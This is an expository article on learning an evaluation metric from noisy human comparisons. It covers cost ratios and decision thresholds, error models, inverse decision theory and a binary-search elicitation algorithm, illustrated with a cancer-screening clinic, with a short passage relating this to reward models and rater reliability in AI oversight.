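# Learning an evaluation metric from noisy and conflicting human comparisons

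## The problem of learning a metric from comparisons

An evaluation metric is a function that scores a model or an output, with higher scores for what someone considers better. Accuracy, the share of cases a model labels correctly, is the most familiar example. Often nobody has written down the metric that matters. A doctor may know at once which of two screening tools she prefers but be unable to state the formula behind her choice. Metric elicitation tries to recover such an unstated metric from a person's answers to chosen questions. These are usually pairwise comparisons, in which the person sees two options and says which is better. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, prefer this format because people are often inaccurate at giving absolute scores.

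A hypothetical clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, and can buy one of three classifiers. The last three columns give the total harm from each classifier's errors, expressed as an equivalent number of false alarms, for different views of how bad a missed cancer is.

| Classifier | Missed cancers | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost if a miss counts 1 | Cost if a miss counts 7 | Cost if a miss counts 20 |
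|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 94.0% | 60 | 300 | 820 |
| B | 15 | 90 | 89.5% | 105 | 195 | 390 |
| C | 5 | 250 | 74.5% | 255 | 285 | 350 |

Classifier A has the highest accuracy but misses 40 of the 100 cancers. It is the best choice only if a missed cancer is less than 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Between 2.8 and 16 times, B is best, and above 16, C is best. In the lecture slides *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, Koyejo poses a similar three-way choice and notes that the answer depends on the setting, because a false negative in cancer diagnosis can kill, while a false positive in predicting reoffending can keep someone in prison too long.

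Accuracy favours A because it weights both errors equally, and this default is very common. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at two of them, the machine learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, with a share above 50%.

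### Weights, and why only their ratio matters

A confusion matrix is a table of a classifier's true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). For classifier B the counts are 85, 90, 15 and 810, or 0.085, 0.090, 0.015 and 0.810 as shares of all patients. The number of patients with cancer is the same whichever classifier the clinic buys, so the shares TP and FN always add up to 0.1, and FP and TN to 0.9. TP and TN therefore determine the whole table.

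A linear metric is a weighted sum of measured quantities. For a confusion matrix, Hiranandani and colleagues write it as

φ = m₁₁·TP + m₀₀·TN + m₀

Here m₁₁ is the gain from finding a cancer that the classifier would otherwise have missed, m₀₀ is the gain from sparing a healthy patient a false alarm, and m₀ is a constant. Suppose the clinic actually considers a missed cancer seven times as bad as a false alarm. Then m₁₁ = 7, m₀₀ = 1 and m₀ = −1.6, and B scores 7 × 0.085 + 0.810 − 1.6 = −0.195, which is as bad as 195 false alarms per 1,000 patients in the table. Accuracy is the linear metric with both weights equal to 1 and no constant. Some well-known metrics are not linear, such as the F-measure, which is a ratio of two such sums.

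The person who answers the questions is called the annotator, or usually the "oracle" in theoretical papers. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) lets the annotator be one expert, a group of experts or an entire population of users, whose engagement with two deployed versions of a product counts as the answer. An annotator who makes no mistakes prefers one confusion matrix to another exactly when the first has a higher φ. At the clinic, she would choose B over both A and C. A learner can conclude from the choice over A that her ratio is above 2.8, and from the choice over C that it is below 16.

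Further answers cannot reveal whether her weights are 7 and 1 or 14 and 2. Doubling both weights doubles every difference between scores, and adding a constant raises every score equally, so neither changes the order of the classifiers. Elkan (2001) makes the same point in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* about the costs behind individual decisions: a two-by-two cost table has only one degree of freedom that affects the decision. Hiranandani and colleagues therefore fix the length of the weight vector at 1. The clinic's (7, 1) becomes (0.990, 0.141), and the only unknown is the vector's direction, which here is an angle of about 8 degrees.

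The constant m₀ also stays unknown. This is harmless when everyone compares classifiers on the same patients, but it can mislead when they do not. Elkan discusses a published cost table for German loan applications that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to either correct decision. Compare a bank that has one customer for each of the four combinations of customer and decision with a bank that has four good customers and lends to them all. The second bank is 8 units better off in money, but only 6 according to the table. The table still ranks lending policies correctly on any one set of applicants, because its totals then differ from the true accounts only by a constant. Similarly, a metric learned from comparisons can rank classifiers within one clinic without being fit to compare two clinics with different rates of disease.

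### From a ratio to a decision threshold

Most methods for eliciting a linear metric rely on its link to a decision threshold, the probability of the positive class at or above which a case is labelled positive. The link follows from looking at one patient. Let p be the probability that this patient has cancer. Raising the alarm costs 1 if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Staying silent costs 7 if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is 7p. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

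1 − p ≤ 7p, that is, when p ≥ 1/(1 + 7) = 0.125.

A linear metric adds up over patients, so a classifier that chooses the label with the higher expected score for each patient also has the best total. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the threshold is in general m₀₀/(m₁₁ + m₀₀), provided that both weights are positive (a correct label is worth more than a wrong one). Each ratio of weights corresponds to exactly one threshold, and vice versa. The clinic's two answers, which put the ratio between 2.8 and 16, therefore also put the threshold between 0.059 and 0.263. Only one number has to be found, so a binary search can find the metric.

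The derivation assumes that p is the patient's true probability of disease. Flores and colleagues state the result for calibrated models, in which 12.5% of the patients given a risk of 12.5% have the disease. If a model's risks are systematically too high, the clinic's ratio is still 7, but 0.125 is no longer the right threshold for that model's scores.

Clinicians already use the conversion in the opposite direction. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Thresholds are expected to vary between doctors, and between one doctor's patients. A younger man with school-age children may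 care most about catching a lethal cancer early, while another patient may dread invasive procedures. But Vickers and colleagues consider it unreasonable to demand a risk above 20% before a prostate biopsy, which corresponds to treating a missed cancer as four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Inferring such weights from someone's decisions on individual cases, without comparing classifiers, is called inverse decision theory.

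### When the annotator answers wrongly

At a ratio of 7, classifier A's errors are equivalent to 300 false alarms per 1,000 patients, and classifier C's to 285. With a gap of only 15, a careful doctor could easily get the comparison wrong. The harm from a wrong answer depends on where wrong answers can occur, and there are two main assumptions about this in the literature.

Hiranandani and colleagues adopt the near-tie error model, in which an answer can be wrong only when the two options' scores differ by less than some tolerance. If the tolerance is 50 false alarms per 1,000 patients, the doctor could get A against C wrong, but not A against B (a gap of 105) or B against C (a gap of 90). If she wrongly picks A over C, the learner will infer that her ratio is below about 6.6. Her true ratio is 7, so the error is small.

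Under random error, any answer may be wrong with some probability. In the simplest version, every answer flips independently with the same probability, below one half. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) describes this as the easiest kind of noise to handle. The doctor may now also pick A over B by mistake. A learner who trusts that answer will place her ratio below 2.8 and search in the wrong region from then on. Repeating the question helps here, because when mistakes are independent, the majority answer is right in the long run. Repetition need not help with near ties, because the definition of near-tie error allows the annotator to give the same wrong answer every time.

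The Bradley–Terry model is a form of random error in which mistakes become likelier as the gap shrinks. It makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A leads by 1, the annotator prefers A with probability 0.73. Doubling the weights raises the lead to 2 and the probability to 0.88, so the overall size of the weights measures how consistently the annotator answers. This size had no meaning for an annotator without errors. The best classifier still depends only on the ratio of the weights.

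### What counts as success

Sample complexity is the number of answers needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. The symbol ε denotes the largest acceptable error, and δ denotes the acceptable chance of exceeding it. If the clinic wants its threshold to within ε = 0.01 with δ = 0.05, a method's estimate must fall between 0.115 and 0.135 in at least 95% of runs, which corresponds to a ratio between 6.4 and 7.7. When the learner picks the questions, papers call the number of answers needed the query complexity.

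The ε is meaningless until we specify how the error is measured. Predicting the annotator's next answer, recovering her weights, and choosing the best model are easy to confuse, but a method can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another.

Ge and colleagues distinguish prediction from recovery. They measure prediction by the probability that the learned metric and the true one disagree about a new pair from the same source as the training pairs, and recovery by the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. Their counterexample uses pairs in which one option is better on every measured quantity. At the clinic, this would mean always showing the doctor one classifier that has both fewer missed cancers and fewer false alarms than the other. She would pick the better one every time, as would a doctor with a ratio of 1 or 50. A learner can therefore predict her answers to such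 questions perfectly, but no number of these answers will bring it closer to her weights.

Noise can make the weights recoverable in this case. If the doctor's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, how often she picks the better classifier depends on the size of the gap between the two, which depends on her weights. Ge and colleagues give this as the reason earlier positive results do not contradict their own. Those earlier results therefore depend heavily on the noise model being right, since all the information about the weights comes from the pattern of mistakes.

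Choosing the best model can be much easier than recovering the weights. Two answers identified B as the best of the three classifiers, although they only narrowed the ratio to between 2.8 and 16. But suppose a vendor then offers classifier D, with 10 missed cancers and 150 false alarms. D beats B only if the ratio is above 12, and the clinic does not yet know whether it is. A metric for judging or training future models therefore requires the weights, or at least a much narrower range for them.

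Hiranandani and colleagues give separate guarantees for the two aims. The first is that their procedure finds a classifier whose score is close to the best attainable. The second is that the learned weights are close to the true ones, and it explicitly requires that patients' risks be neither too sparse nor too concentrated near the best threshold. If hardly any patient has a risk between 10% and 15%, for example, thresholds of 0.10 and 0.15 produce nearly the same classifier, so an annotator has almost nothing to compare. The clinic could use either threshold with little loss, but the comparison would not help it much in learning its own ratio.

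### From shoppers to AI oversight

Economists and psychologists studied preference elicitation long before machine learning researchers did; Koyejo cites work by Samuelson from 1938. In the economic version that Hiranandani and colleagues describe, the aim is to learn what people value from what they buy at posted prices. The standard methods do not carry over to classifiers, because classifiers have no posted prices and nobody buys them during an evaluation. The 2019 paper therefore restated the problem as comparing confusion matrices and called this metric elicitation, using a cancer doctor as its example. Hiranandani's thesis adds fairness as a second use. Common fairness metrics often contradict one another, and a group of ethicists could act as the annotator to decide which metric, or what mixture of them, applies to a given task.

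The training of large language models raises the problem again at a far larger scale. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of outputs, fit a scoring function (a reward model) to them, and train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is an evaluation metric learned from comparisons. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that human judgements are critical at every stage of this process, from curating data to auditing the finished system, and that their cognitive and social properties remain under-examined. The UK AI Security Institute lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda. Independent random flips do not describe errors of that kind. Nor is there any reason to expect them only near ties. (Annotators may also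 disagree because they hold different values, which is not an error at all.)

Combining several raters' votes can still leave many errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on questions with known answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Committees of three unaided raters, deciding by plurality vote, were right 62.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that were also hard for AI models, so this figure does not estimate how often people err in general. On the questions that one AI model got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time, while committees whose members had first seen candidate answers from that model were right 20.6% of the time. The comparison is observational, but it is what one would expect if the raters were picking up the model's mistakes. Adding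 more raters who make the same mistake would not correct the answer.

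## Choosing what people are asked to judge

In the clinic example, the doctor compared classifiers by their error counts. The clinic could also have asked her to rate each classifier or decide what to do about individual patients. If the system wrote text, she could have compared two of its outputs. These questions rest on different assumptions about her, and they use her time differently.

| Question | Example at the clinic | What it assumes | What it costs |
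|---|---|---|---|
| Rate one option | How good is classifier B, from 1 to 5? | Annotators use the scale in the same way | One answer per option |
| Compare two error tables | 15 missed cancers and 90 false alarms, or 5 and 250? | The table contains everything that matters to her | Few answers, but each is about an abstract summary |
| Decide one case | Would you order a biopsy for this patient? | The learner knows the patient's risk | Many decisions, though they may already be on record |
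| Compare two outputs | Which of these two letters explains the result better? | She can put the outputs in order | Up to one answer per pair, and 50 outputs make 1,225 pairs |

### Ratings against comparisons

Annotators often use the same rating scale differently, so an average of their ratings reflects their habits as well as the quality of what they rated. Comparisons avoid this problem because annotators only put the items in order.

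In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected both ratings and comparisons from the same 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres. Each specialist rated the 50 paintings in one genre from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, each compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed. This produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

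| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one expert's ranking and the group's, lowest to highest expert | 0.777–0.923 | 0.714–0.870 |
| Agreement among the five experts' rankings (Kendall's W, where 1 means identical) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Agreement on single pairs beyond chance (Fleiss' κ) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Total expert time | about 108 hours | about 7 hours |

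For the two rows about pairs, Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into the comparisons they imply. An expert's ranking from comparisons uses 612 answers per quality, while a ranking from ratings uses only 50, so errors average out better in the ranking from comparisons. The larger number of answers gives no advantage on single pairs, but comparisons still did better there. Some of that remaining difference may come from the five-point scale, which makes many paintings tie. The experts also always rated the paintings before comparing them, so familiarity may have helped the comparisons.

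Experts used the rating scale very differently. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. An expert who uses the ends of the scale has more influence on an average than one who stays in the middle. Comparisons were also noisy. When the same pair came up again later, experts repeated their earlier answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time.

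Comparing took about 15 times as long as rating in total, at roughly seven hours per expert instead of half an hour. If expert time is limited, it may therefore be better to collect ratings from more people. One expert's comparisons gave a ranking that correlated 0.860 with the full panel's, while ratings from three experts reached 0.910 and took under an hour and a half altogether. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the comparisons were checked against the panel's ranking from comparisons and the ratings against its ranking from ratings. Zhao and colleagues could probably have used fewer pairs. In a trial with an AI model's judgements, half of all possible pairs gave almost the same ranking as the complete set, and adding pairs had stopped making much difference well before that point.

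A single comparison is sometimes quicker than a single rating. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) surveyed very few raters, and found that a comparison of abstract paintings took 13.9 seconds and a rating took 25.3. For representational paintings, the times were 7.5 and 29.2 seconds. Agreement was better with comparisons for some raters and with ratings for others. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time advantage when people judged captions, although comparisons were more reliable. Reading the captions took much of the time in both formats, and the paper suggests that comparisons save more time when a rating requires more thought.

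Comparisons alone cannot show whether the best option is any good. A clinic that only compares classifiers could rank three of them correctly and still not know that all three are too poor to buy. Zhao and colleagues therefore combined comparisons with ratings. They used the comparisons to order the paintings, and set the scale with a few paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on. With these anchors, the scores from two methods of converting comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale. Without the anchors, the methods still produced similar rankings, but their scores were further apart.

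### What an error table leaves out

Comparing error tables is efficient because one answer covers thousands of cases, but it works only if the annotator regards all errors in the same cell as equally bad. This assumption failed in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), where participants rated an AI system that looked for people near railway tracks. A confusion matrix counts every missed person as a false negative, but the average rating was 44.8 when the system missed people directly in front of the train and 84.9 when it missed people far away and outside the train's path.

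Similarly, the clinic's doctor may care much more about missing an aggressive cancer than a slow-growing one. If classifiers B and C miss different kinds of cancer, the clinic can infer little from her choice between their totals of 15 and 5 about the ratio she would apply to either kind. The clinic could list the two kinds separately, but it would then have to learn more than one ratio.

The annotator must also be able to turn a table of counts into a judgement about patients. (The section on binary search covers a user study of such comparisons.) One reason to doubt that annotators can do this well is the description–experience gap, a difference between the choices people make from stated probabilities and those they make after seeing outcomes for themselves. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, illustrate it with a choice between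 a 10% chance of losing 32, which is an average loss of 3.2, and a certain loss of 3. When people read these numbers, most choose the certain loss, as if the 10% chance counted for more than 10%. When they learn by pressing buttons and watching the results, most choose the gamble, as if the rare loss counted for less.

For events with a probability of 5% or lower, the average gap was 13.3 percentage points. It was 18.7 points for choices between a risky and a safe option, and 7 points when both options were risky. These figures come from studies of money gambles, but Hertwig and Wulff report that researchers have also found a gap in other areas, including medical judgements.

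Much of the gap comes from small samples. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig looked at more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people for *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. The largest cause of the gap was that people stopped looking before they had seen all the possible outcomes. The same could easily happen at the clinic. Classifier B misses 15 cancers per 1,000 patients, so a doctor who has followed 50 of its patients has a 47% chance of having seen no missed cancers. She may well think better of B than a colleague who has only read the table does.

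The gap persisted even when there was almost no sampling error, and its direction is disputed. In *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues report two reanalyses and three new experiments in which the gap reversed once they controlled for sampling biases. So a learner cannot correct answers about error tables by a standard amount. The gap also doesn't show which answer is closer to what the person values, since the table is abstract, though complete, and she has only a few vivid cases of her own.

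Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023), in *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, cite the gap as a reason to prefer decisions on individual cases to comparisons of confusion matrices. Their reasoning is plausible, but they ran no experiments with people. The advantage also depends on how the learner presents the cases. If the doctor reads "this patient has a 12% risk" on a screen, she is still deciding from a description. Her ordinary decisions about her own patients are closer to decisions from experience.

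### Inverse decision theory

Inverse decision theory infers a person's weights from such decisions. Earlier researchers had applied it to doctors who choose treatments based on a few test results. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gave the first analysis of how many decisions the method needs.

A decision-maker sees a case x, such as a patient's records, and answers yes or no. The correct answer is uncertain, and q(x) is the probability that it is yes. Let C₁₀ be the cost of a false alarm, C₀₁ the cost of a miss, and C₁₁ and C₀₀ the costs of a correct yes and a correct no. As Elkan found, only one combination of the four affects the decision, and Laidlaw and Russell write it as

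c = (C₁₀ − C₀₀) / (C₁₀ + C₀₁ − C₀₀ − C₁₁)

An optimal decision-maker says yes when q(x) ≥ c, so c is the decision threshold from the previous section (0.125 at the clinic). A doctor with a higher c is more reluctant to order an unnecessary biopsy.

To find c, the learner computes the risk q(x) for every past case and sorts the cases from lowest to highest. If the doctor is optimal, all the patients she sent home come before all those she sent for a biopsy. If the highest risk in the first group was 11% and the lowest in the second was 14%, then c lies between 0.11 and 0.14, and any value in between fits her decisions.

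The estimate is within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of observed decisions m satisfies

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c·ε)

where log is the natural logarithm and p_c is the density of cases near the threshold. More precisely, at least a share p_c·ε of all cases must have a risk within ε above c, and at least the same share within ε below it.

The estimate is close enough whenever the learner has seen at least one case in each of these two bands, because the doctor's answers then show that c lies between those two cases. One random case misses the upper band with probability at most 1 − p_c·ε, so m independent cases all miss it with probability at most (1 − p_c·ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−m·p_c·ε). The same holds for the lower band. The chance of missing at least one band is therefore at most 2e^(−m·p_c·ε), and setting this equal to δ gives the formula.

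For δ = 0.05, ε = 0.02 and p_c = 1, the numerator is log(40) = 3.689 and the denominator is 0.02, so the learner needs 185 decisions. The estimate for the clinic would then fall between 0.105 and 0.145, which corresponds to a ratio between 5.9 and 8.5. The density would be 1 if patients' risks were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, but in a screening programme most patients have very low risks, so the density around 0.125 could be much lower.

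| p_c | Cases within 0.02 of the threshold, on each side | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 185 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 369 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 1,845 |
| 0 | none | no number is enough |

In each of the first three rows, only about seven decisions are expected to fall within 0.02 of the threshold, and the rest contribute very little. If the learner could choose the patients, five well-placed questions would be enough if the doctor never erred. Robertson and colleagues develop this interactive version, which a later section explains.

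Laidlaw and Russell show that when the learner only observes, no method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor. With the same δ, ε and p_c, some decision problems require more than 14 decisions, whatever the method. The true minimum could therefore be well below 185, but it must still grow in proportion to 1/(p_c·ε).

As with the threshold rule, the risks must be the true ones. If a model outputs 25% for patients whose real risk is 12.5%, the doctor's threshold will appear to be 25%, and the learner will infer a ratio of 3 instead of 7. A similar error occurs if the doctor misperceives the risk. If her ratio is 7 but she perceives a 5% risk as 12.5%, she will start ordering biopsies at 5% and will seem to consider a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people may not minimise expected loss as their analysis assumes.

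### Why clear-cut cases reveal nothing

Laidlaw and Russell describe a traveller who has tested negative for a dangerous disease on a test that is never wrong. Nobody would quarantine this traveller, however much they cared about public health or freedom of movement. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people with different priorities may decide differently, and their decisions reveal those priorities.

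If every case is certain, q(x) is always 0 or 1 and p_c is 0. Two people with c = 0.4 and c = 0.6 then make exactly the same decisions, so the learner cannot tell them apart even with an unlimited record. Any learning method will be wrong about at least one of them at least half the time.

Uncertain cases do not help either if none of them lies near the threshold. If all the clinic's patients had a risk either below 2% or above 60%, a doctor with a ratio of 2 would make the same decisions as a doctor with a ratio of 40.

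The informative cases are probably also the hardest for the doctor, since she is almost indifferent in them. Some methods for choosing questions deliberately favour easy ones, because people answer them more reliably. Laidlaw and Russell see a trade-off, as easy questions make the person's task simpler but the learner's task harder. Their theorem assumes that the doctor makes no mistakes. If she mistakenly sends a patient with a 15% risk home and orders a biopsy for one with a 13% risk, no threshold fits both decisions.

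### Decision-makers who are not optimal

A doctor may pursue her goals imperfectly, for example by overlooking part of a patient's record. A learner that copies her decisions would copy this mistake. If the learner can recover her c, it can instead build a rule that serves her goals better than her own decisions do.

The assumption that the doctor's decisions are close to optimal is too weak on its own to determine her c. Suppose few patients have risks between 0.4 and 0.6. A doctor who uses a threshold of 0.4 is exactly optimal if her c is 0.4, and nearly optimal if her c is 0.6, because the wrong threshold affects so few patients. Her decisions are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell which c she has, no matter how much data we collect. Laidlaw and Russell prove that this problem can arise however small the permitted loss is.

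They assume instead that the doctor considers only a restricted set of rules and picks the best one in it for her c. For instance, a doctor in a busy emergency room might decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack using only blood pressure and heart rate, but make the best possible use of those two measurements.

**When the learner knows the restriction,** it can recover c as before by replacing q(x) with the probability based on only the information the doctor uses. Suppose the clinic's doctor ignores family history and sends home a patient whose true risk is 20%, but whose risk based on the rest of the record is 8%. Using the true risk would wrongly put c above 0.20 and the ratio below 4. The 8% figure implies only that c is above 0.08, which is consistent with the correct value of 0.125.

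For restricted sets in general, Laidlaw and Russell define this replacement probability as the highest c at which the best available rule would still give a yes decision for the case. The definition works if raising c only changes decisions from yes to no, which is true whenever the restriction means ignoring certain features. The number of decisions is again log(2/δ)/(p_c·ε), with p_c now measured on the replacement probabilities. Under the same conditions as before, 185 decisions are still enough.

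**When the learner does not know the restriction,** it has to find a set of rules and a value of c that together explain every decision. The number of decisions that suffices is then, up to logarithmic factors, of the order of

(α/ε + 1/ε²) · (d + log(1/δ)) / p_c

The VC dimension d measures how many different patterns of decisions the candidate rules can produce. The main change from the case where the learner knows the restriction is the term 1/ε². When this term dominates, halving the acceptable error roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed, instead of doubling it. Laidlaw and Russell construct a problem in which any method needs a number of decisions proportional to 1/ε², so a better proof could not remove this term in general. Their analysis does not settle how the minimum number depends on d.

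The quantity α comes from a further condition on the smallest share of cases on which any of a rival set's optimal rules disagrees with the doctor. For each rival set, if the doctor's c changed slightly, this share must not grow by more than a proportional amount, and α sets the limit. In particular, a rival set that matches her perfectly at her present c must also be able to match her at every other c.

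If this condition fails, c may be impossible to recover. In one of Laidlaw and Russell's examples, each case has two features that are always both positive or both negative. One person looks only at the first feature and has c = 0.4, which means they consider a miss 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Another looks only at the second feature and has c = 0.6, which means they consider a false alarm 1.5 times as bad as a miss. Each says yes exactly when their feature is positive, so they agree on every case. To tell them apart, the learner would have to find out which feature each person uses, perhaps by asking.

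The relevant part of the bound grows slowly with the length of the record. If the doctor uses s of the n features, this part grows with s·log(n). For a doctor who relies on three features, expanding the record from 100 features to 10,000 only doubles it. The learner should choose the smallest set of features that explains her decisions. The guarantee requires that any other set either give the same probabilities or lead to decisions that differ from hers in at least some minimum share of cases.

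The method can also check whether someone applies the same standard to different groups. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating c separately for patients with and without insurance. If the two values differ, the doctor weighs the same mistakes differently for the two groups. Each group needs its own borderline cases, so the clinic would have to observe about 185 decisions per group to estimate each c to within 0.02, even at a density of 1.

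### Which question to ask

Past decisions are the natural starting point when a reliable risk model exists and the records include many borderline cases. They take no extra expert time and come from real work. But the learner should first check how the decisions were made. If doctors were following a guideline that required a biopsy above 10% risk, the estimated c will reflect the guideline rather than the doctors' own values.

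Comparisons of error tables are more suitable when such records do not exist, or when the person responsible for the choice, such as a hospital manager, never decides individual cases. The tables should separate any errors that this person considers unequally serious. It also helps to ask about a few individual cases near the threshold that the answers imply. If the two kinds of question give very different ratios, the learner should not trust either yet.

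Letters, summaries and pictures usually have no correct label, so people can't compare confusion matrices or set a probability threshold. Comparing the outputs themselves is better if ranking them matters most and annotators have enough time. Ratings are necessary if the clinic must also decide whether any output is good enough to use, and they may be preferable when experts have little time.

Our clinic, which is choosing a classifier, already knows that the doctor's threshold lies between 0.059 and 0.263. It can count how many of her past patients had a risk in that range. If several hundred did, the clinic may be able to choose using her records alone, but if only a handful did, it will have to ask her.

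## Finding a two-way trade-off by binary search

If the clinic has too few borderline patients in its records, it has to ask the doctor to compare error tables. Hiranandani and colleagues worked out which tables to show her. Their algorithm uses a form of binary search to find the decision threshold she likes best, and that threshold determines the ratio of her weights.

### The error tables a classifier can reach

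Many error tables are impossible to achieve. No classifier at the clinic finds every cancer without any false alarms, and a question about such a classifier would give the learner no useful information. The learner therefore needs the set of achievable tables.

Each classifier can be plotted as a point, with TP on the horizontal axis and TN on the vertical axis. At the clinic, TP runs from 0 to 0.1 and TN from 0 to 0.9. A classifier that flags everyone is at (0.1, 0), and one that flags nobody is at (0, 0.9). The achievable points form a convex set, meaning every point on the straight line between two achievable points is also achievable. To reach the point halfway between two classifiers, for example, the clinic could toss a coin for each patient and use one classifier on heads and the other on tails.

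The best classifiers lie on the upper right edge of this set, called the upper boundary. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that each of them flags the patients whose risk is at or above some threshold. For example, if the clinic can flag only 150 patients, it will find the most cancers by flagging the 150 with the highest risks, which is a threshold rule. The learner can therefore ignore all other classifiers and vary a single threshold between 0 and 1.

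The proof assumes that patients' risks vary continuously, with no gaps and no large groups sharing exactly the same risk. The upper boundary then curves smoothly outward, and each ratio of weights has exactly one best point on it.

### Why the score has a single peak

For the doctor's linear metric, the single peak follows from the threshold rule. Raising the threshold removes alarms for the lowest-risk patients first. This raises her score while those patients' risk is below 0.125 and lowers it after that, so her score peaks at a threshold of 0.125.

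Hiranandani and colleagues prove the same for every metric that increases with both TP and TN and is quasiconcave, which means that a mixture of two tables never scores below the worse of the two. For any three thresholds in order, the middle classifier has more TP and more TN than some mixture of the outer two, because the boundary curves outward. It therefore scores at least as well as that mixture, and so at least as well as the worse of the outer two. This means the score can't dip in the middle, which rules out two separate peaks.

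### Four comparisons per round

Suppose the clinic has a well-calibrated risk model that makes the following errors per 1,000 patients. Classifiers A and B from the earlier example are this model at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.125. The learner is not given the last column, which is in false-alarm equivalents.

| Threshold | Missed cancers | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
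| 0.125 | 15 | 90 | 195 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 50 | 218 |
| 0.375 | 33 | 30 | 261 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 300 |
| 0.75 | 65 | 6 | 461 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 700 |

In each round, the learner divides the current interval into four equal parts. This gives five thresholds, and the doctor compares each one with the next. Her four answers determine which half of the interval to keep:

- If she prefers the second threshold to the middle one, the peak is in the lower half.
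- If she prefers the middle threshold to both of its neighbours, the peak is in the middle half.
- If she prefers the fourth threshold to the middle one, the peak is in the upper half.

**Round 1.** The thresholds are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The doctor prefers 0.25 over 0, 0.25 over 0.5, 0.5 over 0.75, and 0.75 over 1. Her score is lower at 0.5 than at 0.25, so the learner keeps the interval from 0 to 0.5.

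In round 2, the thresholds are 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5. She prefers 0.125 to 0, but in each later comparison she prefers the lower threshold. The learner keeps the interval from 0 to 0.25.

In round 3 the middle threshold is 0.125. She prefers it to both neighbours, so the learner keeps the middle half, from 0.0625 to 0.1875.

Sometimes the answers imply a dip in the score, for example if she prefers both neighbours to the middle threshold. This can happen even without mistakes, because error tables from a limited number of patients form a slightly bumpy boundary. The algorithm then proceeds as if the score were rising through those three thresholds, an arbitrary default that lets the search continue.

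### How many comparisons are enough

The interval shrinks from 1 to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.03125. With a tolerance of 0.05, the search stops after five rounds and 20 comparisons. At the clinic, the final interval runs from 0.109 to 0.141, which corresponds to ratios from 8.1 to 6.1.

The search often doesn't need to start with the whole interval. The doctor's two earlier answers already put her threshold between 0.059 and 0.263, so three rounds are enough. Experts may also be able to rule out extreme thresholds in advance. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) describes discussions with clinicians from several countries about ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The resulting thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%, which corresponds to ratios from 19 down to 1.5. A search within that range would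 also take three rounds.

In general, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to log(1/ε), so a tolerance ten times smaller takes only three or four more rounds. Hiranandani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that relies on pairwise comparisons can improve on this rate. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 contains 20 pieces of width 0.05, and four yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 16 cases, so finding the right piece requires at least five answers.

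The lower bound matches only up to a constant factor, and 20 comparisons is four times this minimum. Hiranandani notes in his thesis that three comparisons per round are enough. If the doctor makes no mistakes, two are enough, because the three rules above use only the comparisons between the middle threshold and its neighbours.

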